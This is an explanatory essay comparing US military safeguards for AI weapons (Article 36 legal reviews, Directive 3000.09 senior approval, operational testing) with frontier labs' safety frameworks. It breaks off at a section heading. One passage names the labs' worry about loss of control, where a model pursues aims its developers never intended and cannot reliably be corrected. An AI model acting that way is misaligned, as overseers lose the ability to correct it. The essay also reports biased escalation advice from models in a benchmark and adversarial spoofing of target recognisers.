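# Military AI Acquisition Safeguards and Frontier Lab Safety Practice: Which Is Stricter?

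## The two systems and what "stricter" means

Military AI acquisition safeguards are the legal reviews, tests and approvals that armed forces use to keep dangerous or unlawful AI weapons out of service. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their procedures have a similar purpose. They test a new model for dangerous abilities, then decide whether to release it and with what protections. The military procedures grew out of decades of rules about buying missiles and aircraft, while the labs wrote most of theirs from 2023 onwards.

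Most of the military evidence comes from the United States, which publishes more of its rules than other states do. Its Department of Defense has also been called the Department of War since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. "The Pentagon" refers to the department under either name.

Neither the high stakes of military work nor the labs' refusals of military requests are enough to show which system is stricter, though people new to the comparison tend to rely on one or the other. The military has reasons to be careful, since its mistakes kill people, and it has the law of war and generations of weapons testing behind it. But it also loses lives when a useful weapon arrives late, which is a reason to move quickly. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous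 weapons, and the dispute grew large enough that the Congressional Research Service wrote a separate briefing on it. Such a refusal restricts what customers do with a company's models, but it doesn't show what limits the company follows when it trains the next one.

### A drone, from requirement to fielding

Suppose the US Army wants a small armed drone that can keep hunting tanks after the enemy has jammed its radio link. Its key part is a learned target recogniser, software that engineers train on labelled images until it can tell a tank from a tractor. The project starts with a requirement, a written statement of what the Army needs the drone to do, against which targets and in what conditions.

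Officials then have to work out what kind of weapon it is. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse the categories. The Pentagon defines them in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected.

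A semi-autonomous weapon can differ from an autonomous one only in how specifically the operator selects the target. If the operator picks out a particular formation of tanks and the drone steers itself into one of them, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends it up a valley to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public text of the Department of Defense's directive, does not treat a whole class of vehicle as a target that someone has selected.

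Suppose the army wants the drone that finds its own tanks. It then meets these checkpoints, roughly in this order:

1. Lawyers make a preliminary weapons review, a legal examination of whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires such reviews; the United States never joined that treaty but reviews weapons under its own rules.
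2. Three top officials decide whether the drone may enter formal development, the stage that follows early design work. This is the first half of what is called senior review.
3. Engineers run developmental tests on the recogniser and the other parts.
4. Soldiers try out the complete drone under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, in an operational test. On large programmes the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) approves the plan and judges the results. Congress created it in 1983 to be independent of the programmes that build the weapons.
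5. Lawyers complete the weapons review.
6. Three top officials decide again, this time on fielding, which means putting the drone into the hands of units for real use. Trials, exercises and experiments don't count.
7. The army certifies that its operators have had the right training, and fields the drone.
8. The army keeps watch on how the drone behaves and retests it when engineers change the software. A large enough change sends it back to senior review.

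### A language model, from training to release

Nobody writes a requirement of this kind for the imaginary language model. Lab executives decide to spend a very large amount of computing power on a system that should beat the last one at nearly everything. Engineers train it on an enormous body of writing and code to predict text, then use examples and feedback to train it to follow instructions and refuse some of them.

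The main checkpoint is a round of evaluations. Staff give the model tasks that test for specific dangers, such as whether it could break into a computer network unaided or help a novice make a biological weapon. They compare the results with the lab's capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the lab has promised stronger safeguards. The lab makes these promises in its safety framework, a published policy that also names who decides. If the model has reached a threshold, engineers add the safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security around the files that contain it. Outside testers may also get some time with the model, usually on terms the lab sets.

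Senior executives then decide whether to release the model. Staff may give them a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The lab publishes a system card with the model, reporting on its evaluations, risks and safeguards. After release, staff look for abuse, close accounts and adjust the model. Release marks the start of use less clearly than fielding does, since the lab's own employees may have worked with the model for weeks before any customer sees it.

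### Why the two institutions worry about different harms

A military buys a system for a stated mission and uses it itself, while a lab builds a general-purpose model and sells access to strangers. In the drone example, the lab's closest counterpart is the manufacturer. The US system leaves the final decisions to the buyer, whereas a lab both builds and inspects its own model.

The stated mission makes testing easier to define. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, argues that it is only useful to ask whether a specific system performs a specific task lawfully in a specific setting, not whether an AI is trustworthy in general. Callahan works for Scale AI, which sells AI testing, so he has an interest in the answer. His example for target recognisers is a convoy of pickup trucks in a region where civilians and irregular fighters drive the same model.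 Testers can build thousands of such ambiguous cases and count the system's errors.

Language models are harder to score. If a model advises on striking a command post near a school, testers have to judge its reasoning, including whether it offered a smaller munition or a different angle of attack, or advised against the strike. Callahan also describes a benchmark that Scale AI built with a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The models they tested were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China, Russia or India. Counting correct answers about trucks would not reveal that bias. These tests are still for a known use, whereas a lab selling to the public has to consider users as different as schoolteachers and malware authors.

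The Pentagon and the labs therefore worry about different risks. The Pentagon worries most about unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to target. This includes collateral damage beyond what the law and their orders allow. Unlawful attacks are a separate problem, because a commander can commit a crime even when a drone hits exactly the intended target. Labs worry most about misuse by customers and about loss of control, in which a model pursues aims its developers never intended and they can't reliably correct it. They also have to consider mass failure, because millions of people may rely on one flawed model. A fleet of drones running the same recogniser has this problem on a smaller scale.

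Both the Department of Defense and frontier labs accept some risk to keep their systems useful. The Department defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and explicitly says this does not mean never firing. Labs make a similar trade-off, since a model that refuses every request is safe but useless.

The two systems have also started to overlap. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". The imaginary language model could therefore be used in a headquarters to draft strike plans for officers to approve. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, so this software might not need the senior review that the drone must go through twice. *Defining Autonomy*,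 from CSIS, recommends that the Pentagon treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would close some of that gap.

### Six questions to ask of any safeguard

"Strict" can mean several things, and a safeguard that is strict in one sense is often lax in another. Six questions separate them.

1. What does it cover? A severe rule with a narrow scope may catch very little. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 directive to reporters, told them that it bans no particular weapon and does not reach early laboratory research and field experiments, as Breaking Defense reported.
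2. What evidence does it demand? A plan to run tests is much cheaper to produce than good results from them.
3. Who decides? The person may want the system to go ahead, or may have a career that doesn't depend on it.
4. Who can waive it? A waiver is an authorised decision to skip a requirement. The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need", a phrase that could stretch a long way in a war.
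5. What happens on breach? The answer may be a prosecution, a cancelled contract, an awkward news story or nothing at all. NSPM-11, for instance, ends with a standard clause that gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.
6. Has it ever stopped anything? This is the hardest to answer. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

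Even a full record would need careful reading on that last point. If reviewers have never rejected a weapon, they may be approving weapons without proper scrutiny, or engineers may be dropping their worst ideas because they know a review is coming, which a list of rejections wouldn't show. Both explanations could also apply to a lab that has never publicly cancelled a release.

### Who can change the rules

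Who can waive a safeguard matters less if someone can simply rewrite it. In the US military, whether someone can do that depends on the kind of document the safeguard is in. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) sets out who signs each kind of document within the department, and statutes take precedence over all of them.

| Type of rule | Who can make or change it | What it does |
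|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Binds the whole department, including the secretary |
| Directive | The secretary or deputy secretary, with minor exceptions | Sets policy and assigns duties, usually in 12 pages or fewer |
| Instruction | Under secretaries and certain other senior officials | Sets policy within one official's field, with general procedures |
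| Manual | Those officials, their principal deputies and some other appointees | Gives detailed procedures |
| Directive-type memorandum | The secretary, the deputy or a senior official, depending on the content | Makes urgent changes, normally for up to two years |
| Secretarial policy memorandum | The secretary or deputy secretary | Sets policy outside the usual drafting process |

A secretarial policy memorandum is more significant than the word "memo" suggests, because the same person signs it as signs a directive. It also skips the standard process, which takes about 160 working days for a new directive once a draft exists, or 192 with an optional early legal review. Memorandums are the quickest way to change policy but among the hardest for outsiders to follow, because the public can't read them on the department's website unless officials specially clear them for release.

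In 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo creating a new manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to top leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). Another memo that year aimed to reform the slow approvals for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

The method was not enough for his plan to create an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for the military's drone efforts, because a new command of that type needs a statute. But *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the project's leaders telling colleagues on 30 November that if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". So a statute stops a secretary from doing certain things,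 but he may still be able to achieve much of the same result with powers he already has.

On this scale, some of the imaginary drone's checkpoints are more secure than others. Abolishing the operational test office would require an act of Congress. Senior review exists only in Directive 3000.09, which the secretary could loosen and the president can order him to revise. In NSPM-11, the White House ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version was publicly known by early December.

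A lab's safety framework is like a directive in that the company that must follow it also wrote it and, unless some outside law applies, can rewrite it.

Congress has so far mostly required the Pentagon to keep it informed. The Congressional Research Service lists statutes under which the secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, tell Congress about waivers, and report every year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons that the United States has approved and deployed. None of these statutes requires the review itself. According to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026), Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill in June 2026 that would guarantee human authority over lethal force. If it becomes law, no secretary will be able to repeal it by memo.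 *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) reported that Congress was still considering safeguards for autonomous systems in late October.

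## Legal review of new weapons

Congress or the Pentagon created most of the drone's checkpoints, but for most countries the weapons review is a treaty duty. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires every state that has joined to determine whether the use of a new weapon would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other international rule that binds that state.

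The duty applies in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon, so it begins well before anyone places an order. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006) sets out when states should carry out reviews. It was written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps states apply it. A state that builds its own weapons should review the design at the concept stage, again as engineers test prototypes, and in any case before it signs a production contract. A state that buys weapons has to run its own review before it signs the contract, and can't rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or another government.

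Reviewers only have to consider a weapon's normal or expected use. Soldiers can misuse almost any weapon, so reviewers who had to rule out every misuse could not approve even ordinary weapons such as rifles.

Article 36 also covers "means" and "methods" of warfare. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) uses "means" for equipment that isn't a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is a general way of fighting, such as bombing from high altitude or attacking with swarms of drones.

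### The tests a reviewer runs

Lawand starts with the narrowest rules and moves to the broadest:

1. Does any rule ban this particular kind of weapon? Treaties bind the states that join them, while customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do and accept as law, binds states more generally. Between them they ban poison, chemical and biological weapons, lasers designed to blind people permanently, and weapons that injure mainly through fragments that X-rays can't find.
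2. Would the weapon cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering? This rule protects enemy soldiers. Reviewers weigh the injury against the military purpose, and some states also ask whether a less harmful weapon would do the job.
3. Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate? It fails if nobody can direct it at a specific military target, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires.
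4. Would it cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment? The United States has persistently objected to this rule.

Beyond these tests, states mainly disagree about the Martens clause, a passage in several treaties that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "public conscience" where no treaty covers their case. Lawand treats the clause as a further test that a weapon could fail. Buchan thinks state practice doesn't support this and that the clause only helps lawyers interpret other rules. The US government told a UN meeting in 2015 that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon. The dispute matters more for autonomous weapons than for most others, because the objection that a machine shouldn't decide to kill a person doesn't fit easily under any of the four tests.

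Countries also differ on whether to consider human rights law. Belgian reviewers consider the right to life under the European Convention on Human Rights, but American reviewers don't usually consider human rights law, according to the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), which collects answers from nine governments. The Americans generally ask whether the weapon would cause superfluous injury, is inherently indiscriminate or belongs to a banned class. If it passes, they look for legal restrictions on how troops may use it.

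A review can end in approval, rejection or approval with conditions. In the Netherlands, reviewers have approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. Conditions bind the armed forces as a whole.

### How many states run reviews

The ICRC's *Legal review of new weapons* (2016) quotes Gilles Giacca, an ICRC legal adviser, who counted 174 parties to the Protocol and between 15 and 20 states known to conduct their own reviews. Many others rely on reviews by other countries or on information from manufacturers, which Lawand says they can't do. Buchan gives similar numbers, over 170 parties and fewer than 20 reviewing states, but his second figure comes from The Strategist's 2019 article *Keeping up with conflict*, so it isn't a new count.

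Some states may review weapons without disclosing it. France and Britain told the ICRC in the 2000s that they ran reviews but did not share their instructions. Giacca's list, however, includes the United States, which is not a party. On these figures, roughly nine in ten parties have no known procedure for a duty that has bound some states since 1978.

The states that do run reviews organise them quite differently. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe these arrangements, as they stood in 2017:

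| State | Who reviews | Force of the finding | When reviewers look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | A committee of six defence ministry members, including a military doctor | Advisory, though commanders usually follow it | When relevant new information appears |
| Germany | A steering group inside the defence ministry | Binding unless someone overrules it | After a significant modification |
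| Netherlands | A working group and a commission advise the defence minister, who decides | The minister's decision binds the armed forces | On request, or after a period that the reviewers set |
| United States | Authorised lawyers in the part of the Pentagon that is acquiring the weapon | The Pentagon can't acquire the weapon until it has met the legal requirements | Depends on the extent of the modification |

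### Why the United States reviews weapons without having joined

The Pentagon issued its first instruction on weapons reviews in October 1974, about three years before the Protocol existed. The United States was already bound by older treaties and customary law, and it could hardly comply with them without checking whether its new weapons violated them. Lawand argues that this reasoning applies to every state, whether or not it has joined the Protocol. Checking can also save money, because a military that discovers late that a weapon is illegal has wasted years of work.

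Today the requirement is in Directive 5000.01, the Pentagon's general policy on acquiring weapons. The United States treats the reviews as its own policy and says that Article 36 is not part of customary law. Buchan reads Israel's position in much the same way. The Netherlands would breach a treaty if it abolished its weapons reviews, whereas an American defence secretary could drop the general requirement by signing a new directive, although the ban on using unlawful weapons would remain.

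While the policy remains in force, some of its requirements are strict. A 2004 Navy instruction barred anyone from acquiring or fielding a weapon without a legal review. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that weapons bought through the Pentagon's faster procedures for urgent needs still require a legal review. In this respect, the legal review is stricter than the senior review of autonomous weapons, which the deputy secretary can waive.

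The rules on timing and evidence are loose. The 1974 instruction required the review before the first production contract, but by 2017 general Pentagon policy let each part of the department choose the stage. That policy also did not specify what evidence the lawyers had to see. The imaginary drone gets its two legal reviews at set points only because Directive 3000.09 requires them for autonomous weapons.

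### A loitering munition with a known error rate

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles an area until it finds a target and dives into it. Suppose an army wants one that finds tanks by itself, and in trials its recogniser picks out 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. A reviewer would want real figures of this kind, because Lawand lists the accuracy and failure rates of the targeting mechanism among the evidence to examine.

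Some of the tests are easy to pass. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class. The ICRC's *working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (August 2026) still only recommends what a treaty on them should contain, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and a rule limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature. A munition that attacks only tanks could probably satisfy both. An ordinary explosive warhead also injures people in ways that military doctors already know, and is unlikely to damage the environment severely or lastingly enough to fail the fourth test.

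The difficult test is whether the munition is inherently indiscriminate. The law sets no error rate at which a weapon fails, and the harm from wrongly picking out 1% of civilian vehicles depends on where the munition is used. If commanders send a batch of these munitions over a valley with 20 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, the recogniser will pick out, on average, 19 tanks and 0.1 civilian vehicles. Over a main road with two tanks and 500 civilian vehicles, it will pick out about two tanks and five civilian vehicles, so most of the vehicles attacked will be civilian.

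The lawyer can therefore conclude that soldiers could use the munition lawfully in the valley, and approve it on condition that nobody launches it over civilian traffic. Buchan gives a similar example of an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. He suggests that the reviewer give commanders a checklist so that they deploy the vehicle only in conditions where it works. A German reviewer would also ask how much lawful use remains under such restrictions, because Germany requires "a sufficiently broad range of meaningful operational scenarios" in which the weapon would be lawful.

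A lawyer reviewing a new weapon can't conclude that any particular attack with it will be lawful. Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is illegal if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military advantage. That depends on who is near the target at the time, which only the commander can judge.

The 1% figure may not hold outside the trials either. Callahan warns that a model with near-perfect accuracy in a clean test can still fail on unusual cases on the battlefield, and that an enemy may create such cases deliberately, for instance by altering a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport. Developers also often can't explain why a neural network gives the answers it does. Without an explanation, Buchan writes, good test results may be "more luck than judgement". He advises reviewers who remain unsure to allow only defensive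 use, allow use only in predictable surroundings, or require direct human control, and to refuse approval if none of these is enough.

### What happens when engineers retrain it

Suppose the army now sends engineers new footage from the front, and they retrain the recogniser on it. In the next trials, it mistakes only 0.5% of civilian vehicles for tanks. It has improved on average, but it has started to confuse combine harvesters with tanks. The lawyer had approved the munition for use away from the roads, on open farmland, where harvesters work.

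Whether an army needs to review a weapon again depends on whose rules it follows. Lawand says reviewers should reassess a weapon after it is modified or when new evidence emerges about its performance. British policy calls for further review after any change in a system's use or capability. Australia plans to keep reviewing autonomous weapons throughout their service. Buchan thinks continuous review is unnecessary and that only a material change makes a weapon "new" again. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but changing defensive software so that it hacks back into enemy networks would.

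Buchan's rule is hard to apply to retraining. The retrained munition has the same warhead and purpose as before, and a better score, so a programme manager could honestly call the change immaterial. The army can find out about the harvesters only by testing for them, and that testing is a good part of the work of a new review.

In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) are most concerned with how long testing takes. They point out that armies have good reasons to retrain fielded models on recent data, but that small changes to the data or the training process can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. Testing one version can take longer than building the next, so lawyers may be clearing a version that engineers have already replaced, while soldiers use an even older one.

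A partial fix could build on Dutch practice, in which reviewers can approve a weapon on the condition that it is reviewed again after a set period. They could presumably also require a new review if tests show that the error rate for any type of civilian vehicle has risen above a stated level. Somebody would still have to run the tests after every update, but lawyers would only have to review the weapon again when something important had changed.

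### Self-review, secrecy and the lack of a penalty

The people who review a weapon usually work for the ministry that wants it. In the United States, they are lawyers in the military department that is buying it. They have some distance from the purchase because they don't run the weapons programme and often ask colleagues in other legal offices to agree with their opinions. Sweden's reviewers are more independent, although they still work on behalf of the government that wants the weapon. Lawand records that the government as a whole appoints the reviewing body, with members from outside the defence ministry, including an international lawyer from the foreign ministry.

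Outsiders can rarely check the result of a review. States have to share their procedures with other parties to the Protocol, but they don't have to publish what they find, and Buchan says they tend to keep reviews secret for national security reasons. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a review may describe a weapon's weak points, but not everything has to be secret. W. Hays Parks, a lawyer for the US Army, told an expert meeting in 2001 that most American review reports were unclassified and that the public could request them.

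Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether reviews ever stop a weapon. In the Netherlands, even the files may not show this, because reviewers warn the requesting office early if they are going to reject a weapon, so that the office can withdraw it or propose another.

Article 36 sets no penalty for states that skip the review, and the lack of an effective one is presumably part of why some do. The usual reply is that the penalties come later, when someone uses the weapon. A state that fights with an illegal weapon is responsible for the breach, and members of its armed forces may face prosecution for war crimes. Buchan sees the review partly as a way for states and soldiers to manage that risk. The risk should motivate armies that expect a court to examine their conduct, but probably does little to motivate others.

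The campaign group Article 36, named after the rule, raises the more basic objection that national reviews may be too narrow to deal with the loss of human control over force, that different countries may reach different answers about the same technology, and that states shouldn't leave such a large decision to weapon reviewers. The group is right that the process is limited, since it requires a legal judgement but not an ethical one. But a state can review its weapons and negotiate a treaty at the same time, so these limits are a reason to supplement reviews rather than abandon them.

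### Software that may not count as a weapon

Software that helps officers choose targets may never be submitted for legal review. Buchan considers two Israeli systems from the war in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and Gospel identifies buildings and other structures as possible targets. In his account, human analysts check the suggestions and officers make the final decisions. He concludes that both systems are still means of warfare because they feed directly into targeting, and that Article 36 therefore covers software of this type. By his reasoning, Article 36 would not cover a program that only maps terrain or helps a pilot navigate.

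American policy is narrower, requiring reviews of weapons and weapon systems but not of means of warfare in general. The Army's definition of a weapon system, as Boulanin and Verbruggen quote it, covers only components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect". The language model that drafts strike plans could therefore fall outside the weapons review as well as senior review, even if officers followed its advice every time.

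Whether software must undergo legal review can depend on where it is installed. The Netherlands and Switzerland say that reviewers must consider a targeting sensor when it is part of a missile system. In some countries, similar software on a laptop may not require review. American lawyers do advise on new methods of warfare where they think it appropriate, and commanders can consult legal advisers about individual attacks. This advice is useful, but nobody is obliged to examine the software before officers begin to rely on it.

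### Reviewing alongside development

Wood and Hamilton want to keep weapons reviews but start the work earlier, whereas many people who complain about slow reviews want to cut them back. They propose that the United States and its NATO allies place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, where engineers could consult them during development. They argue that if a review starts only when a weapon is ready to deploy, officials are already far behind the technology, and engineers have to redo every version built on top of any defect the review finds. Their plan would also help with senior review and testing, which use much of the same evidence.

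Early review is an old idea. Article 36 has always covered study and development, and Lawand called for repeated reviews in 2006. Placing the adviser inside the firm is new. In the case of the loitering munition, such an adviser might have asked about farm machinery while the engineers were still choosing their training images, when the problem would have been much easier to fix than after a trial or on a battlefield.

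The plan's weak point is that firms would choose whether to seek advice, so a company that suspects it has a problem could avoid asking. An adviser who has spent a year helping to shape a weapon may also find it hard to declare it unlawful, so someone else should make the final finding. Wood and Hamilton present the absence of extra oversight as an advantage, and it does help with speed. But their plan would leave self-review and secrecy much as they are, and every retrained model would still need testing.

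Frontier labs face no equivalent of even this imperfect process. Civilian AI law puts other duties on some of them, but no lab has to obtain a legal finding about a model's normal use before building it. If a state that has joined the Protocol later puts the model into a weapon, Article 36 requires the state, not the lab, to review the weapon. A similar rule for labs would be hard to apply because a general-purpose model has no single normal use to assess. Article 36 also allows reviewers to leave out deliberate misuse, which is one of the labs' main worries.

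## Senior approval of autonomous weapons

Because the tank-hunting drone chooses its own targets, it needs senior approval as well as a favourable legal review. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must agree before the Army may develop it, and three must agree again before the Army fields it. War on the Rocks describes these as two rounds of review on top of the usual checks for all weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires both. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued the directive in 2012, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reissued it in January 2023.

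The directive covers more weapons than the senior review does. Its general rules on design, testing and training also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, and to non-lethal force. To find out whether a weapon needs senior review as well, an official has to work through four questions:

1. Does the directive apply to it? The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, and anything that is not a weapon system.
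2. Is it meant to work autonomously in any of its modes? If not, it is semi-autonomous and skips the review.
3. Does an earlier senior review already cover it? Officials don't have to approve the same weapon twice for the same stage.
4. Is it one of the autonomous weapons that the directive exempts?

The drone is armed, picks its own targets, has never been through the review and is meant for attack, so it needs both approvals.

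### The four exemptions

Four categories of weapon skip the senior review, though they still go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, such as a missile that homes in on a target an operator has picked.
- Supervised defences for bases, vehicles and ships with people in them. These may choose their own targets to stop a sudden or overwhelming attack, but the targets must be equipment rather than people.
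- Supervised defences for uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

The second category exists because some attacks come too fast for an operator to approve each shot. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air-defence systems often have a fully automated mode for large salvos of missiles.

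The Pentagon widened the exemptions from senior approval in 2023. For supervised defensive weapons, the 2012 directive exempted only the fixed defence of crewed installations and the onboard defence of crewed platforms. The current directive also exempts the defence of uncrewed vehicles and "networked defense", in which the weapon can be far from the people it protects. Breaking Defense pointed out that a networked weapon could keep firing after losing contact with its supervisor. That might save lives if an enemy jammed the network just before a missile attack, but it might kill people if the weapon malfunctioned, as Patriot launchers did in 2003. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let operators intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable, and they can't do that if they lose the connection.

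Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, was more worried about the word "defending". He told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending it. His example was a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval, even though tanks usually have people inside. The directive partly addresses this by requiring senior review before commanders use an exempt weapon for anything other than the exempt uses. That would stop a commander from sending the robot dog to hunt tanks without review, but it might not stop one from sending it to deliver supplies through a tank battle.

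The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, which can be narrower than what the weapon can do. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the defence company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that, in the field, the operator still had to approve each attack. A military that planned to use such a drone only this way could treat it as semi-autonomous and skip the review. If it later wanted the drone to attack without the operator's go-ahead, it would need senior approval, even if the change took engineers only a few minutes.

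### What the officials have to see

Two officials take part in both decisions: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second most senior officer in the US military. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. All three have to approve, so any one of them can stop the weapon. The latest public text from the Department of Defense lists what they must verify each time, and these are the main points:

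| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Controls, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed it |
| Failures and tampering | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Protections are in place, and someone is monitoring changes in data, surroundings and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed performance under those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
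| Operators | The design keeps attacks within the time and area they intend, or makes the weapon stop or ask | They can understand the controls and switch functions on and off |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the full review |

The first decision therefore rests mainly on a sound design and good plans, and the second on evidence. The Army can build and test prototypes before either decision, because formal development starts only after early design work. But it can't avoid the second decision by calling a weapon a prototype and sending it to war with troops, because under the directive any operational use counts as fielding, however the Army bought the weapon.

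Neither list contains a pass mark. The research under secretary is supposed to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but the directive doesn't set any. If the three officials were reviewing the loitering munition that mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks, they would have to decide whether 1% was acceptable. The directive requires only "sufficient confidence". Human Rights Watch (2023), writing with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, counted that phrase six times in the new version and not once in the old one, which referred to ensuring that weapons were robust. It considers the new wording weaker. The new wording is more realistic, because no test can ensure that a weapon will never fail, but it leaves much to the judgment of the officials who sign.

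None of the signatories runs the programme building the drone, which gives them some distance from it. But they all answer to a defence secretary who may want the drone quickly, and one of them is in charge of weapons buying across the department. The working group that helps them includes lawyers, AI specialists and someone from the operational test office, but all its members are government employees or serving officers.

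The working group can also advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when the service developing it asks. A service that decides its weapon is exempt is expected to record its reasons before development and again before fielding, but people outside the programme won't necessarily check this record. Human Rights Watch complained that it was unclear who decides whether a review is necessary.

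### When a modified weapon has to return

An approved weapon must go through both rounds again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that it falls outside what the officials approved. If the Army wanted the drone to attack supply trucks as well as tanks, it would probably need new approvals. It would also need approval to add autonomy to an older, remotely piloted drone that had never been through the review.

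Retraining is harder to classify. Engineers who retrain the target recogniser on new footage have certainly changed an algorithm, but the directive does not specify how different the result has to be to require a new senior review. The version that confused combine harvesters with tanks might therefore not require one, just as it might not require a new legal review.

The directive's testing rules are stricter here than its approval rules. After a weapon's first operational test, every further change has to go through appropriate testing to make sure it hasn't damaged critical safety features, even if the weapon is semi-autonomous or an exempt autonomous one. So testers should examine every retrained version, while the three officials see only those that somebody judges substantially different. If the tests include farm machinery, the testers will find the problem and could send the drone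 back to the officials.

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive requires every weapon it covers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate it. Pentagon policy never uses the phrase "human in the loop," according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The phrase means that a person has to approve each strike, which is how people often interpret the directive's requirement.

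The confusion extends to the Pentagon. In June 2026, an official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That is hard to reconcile with the directive's definitions. If an operator had to approve every target, every weapon would be semi-autonomous and none would need senior review.

Human judgment can come before the strike. The Congressional Research Service explains that it concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. According to the paper, the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A commander who knows that a valley contains enemy tanks and almost no civilians could set a boundary and a time limit, launch the drone and let it find and attack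 the tanks. That might well be appropriate even if nobody watched the video, but it probably wouldn't be over a main road full of traffic.

There is a good case for this flexibility. A ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to react, while the operator of a drone that circles for an hour has time to look at each target, so a single rule would suit one of them badly. The drawback is that nobody outside the process can tell when the Pentagon has broken the rule. Human Rights Watch points out that neither version of the directive defines an appropriate level or specifies who determines it. The 2023 version also dropped several references to "control", a word the United States has repeatedly opposed in international talks on autonomous weapons. An official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment.

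The narrower requirements are easier to enforce. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or prompt the operator for instructions. Testers can check this by jamming a drone's radio and seeing whether it stays within the intended area.

### Software that never reaches the review

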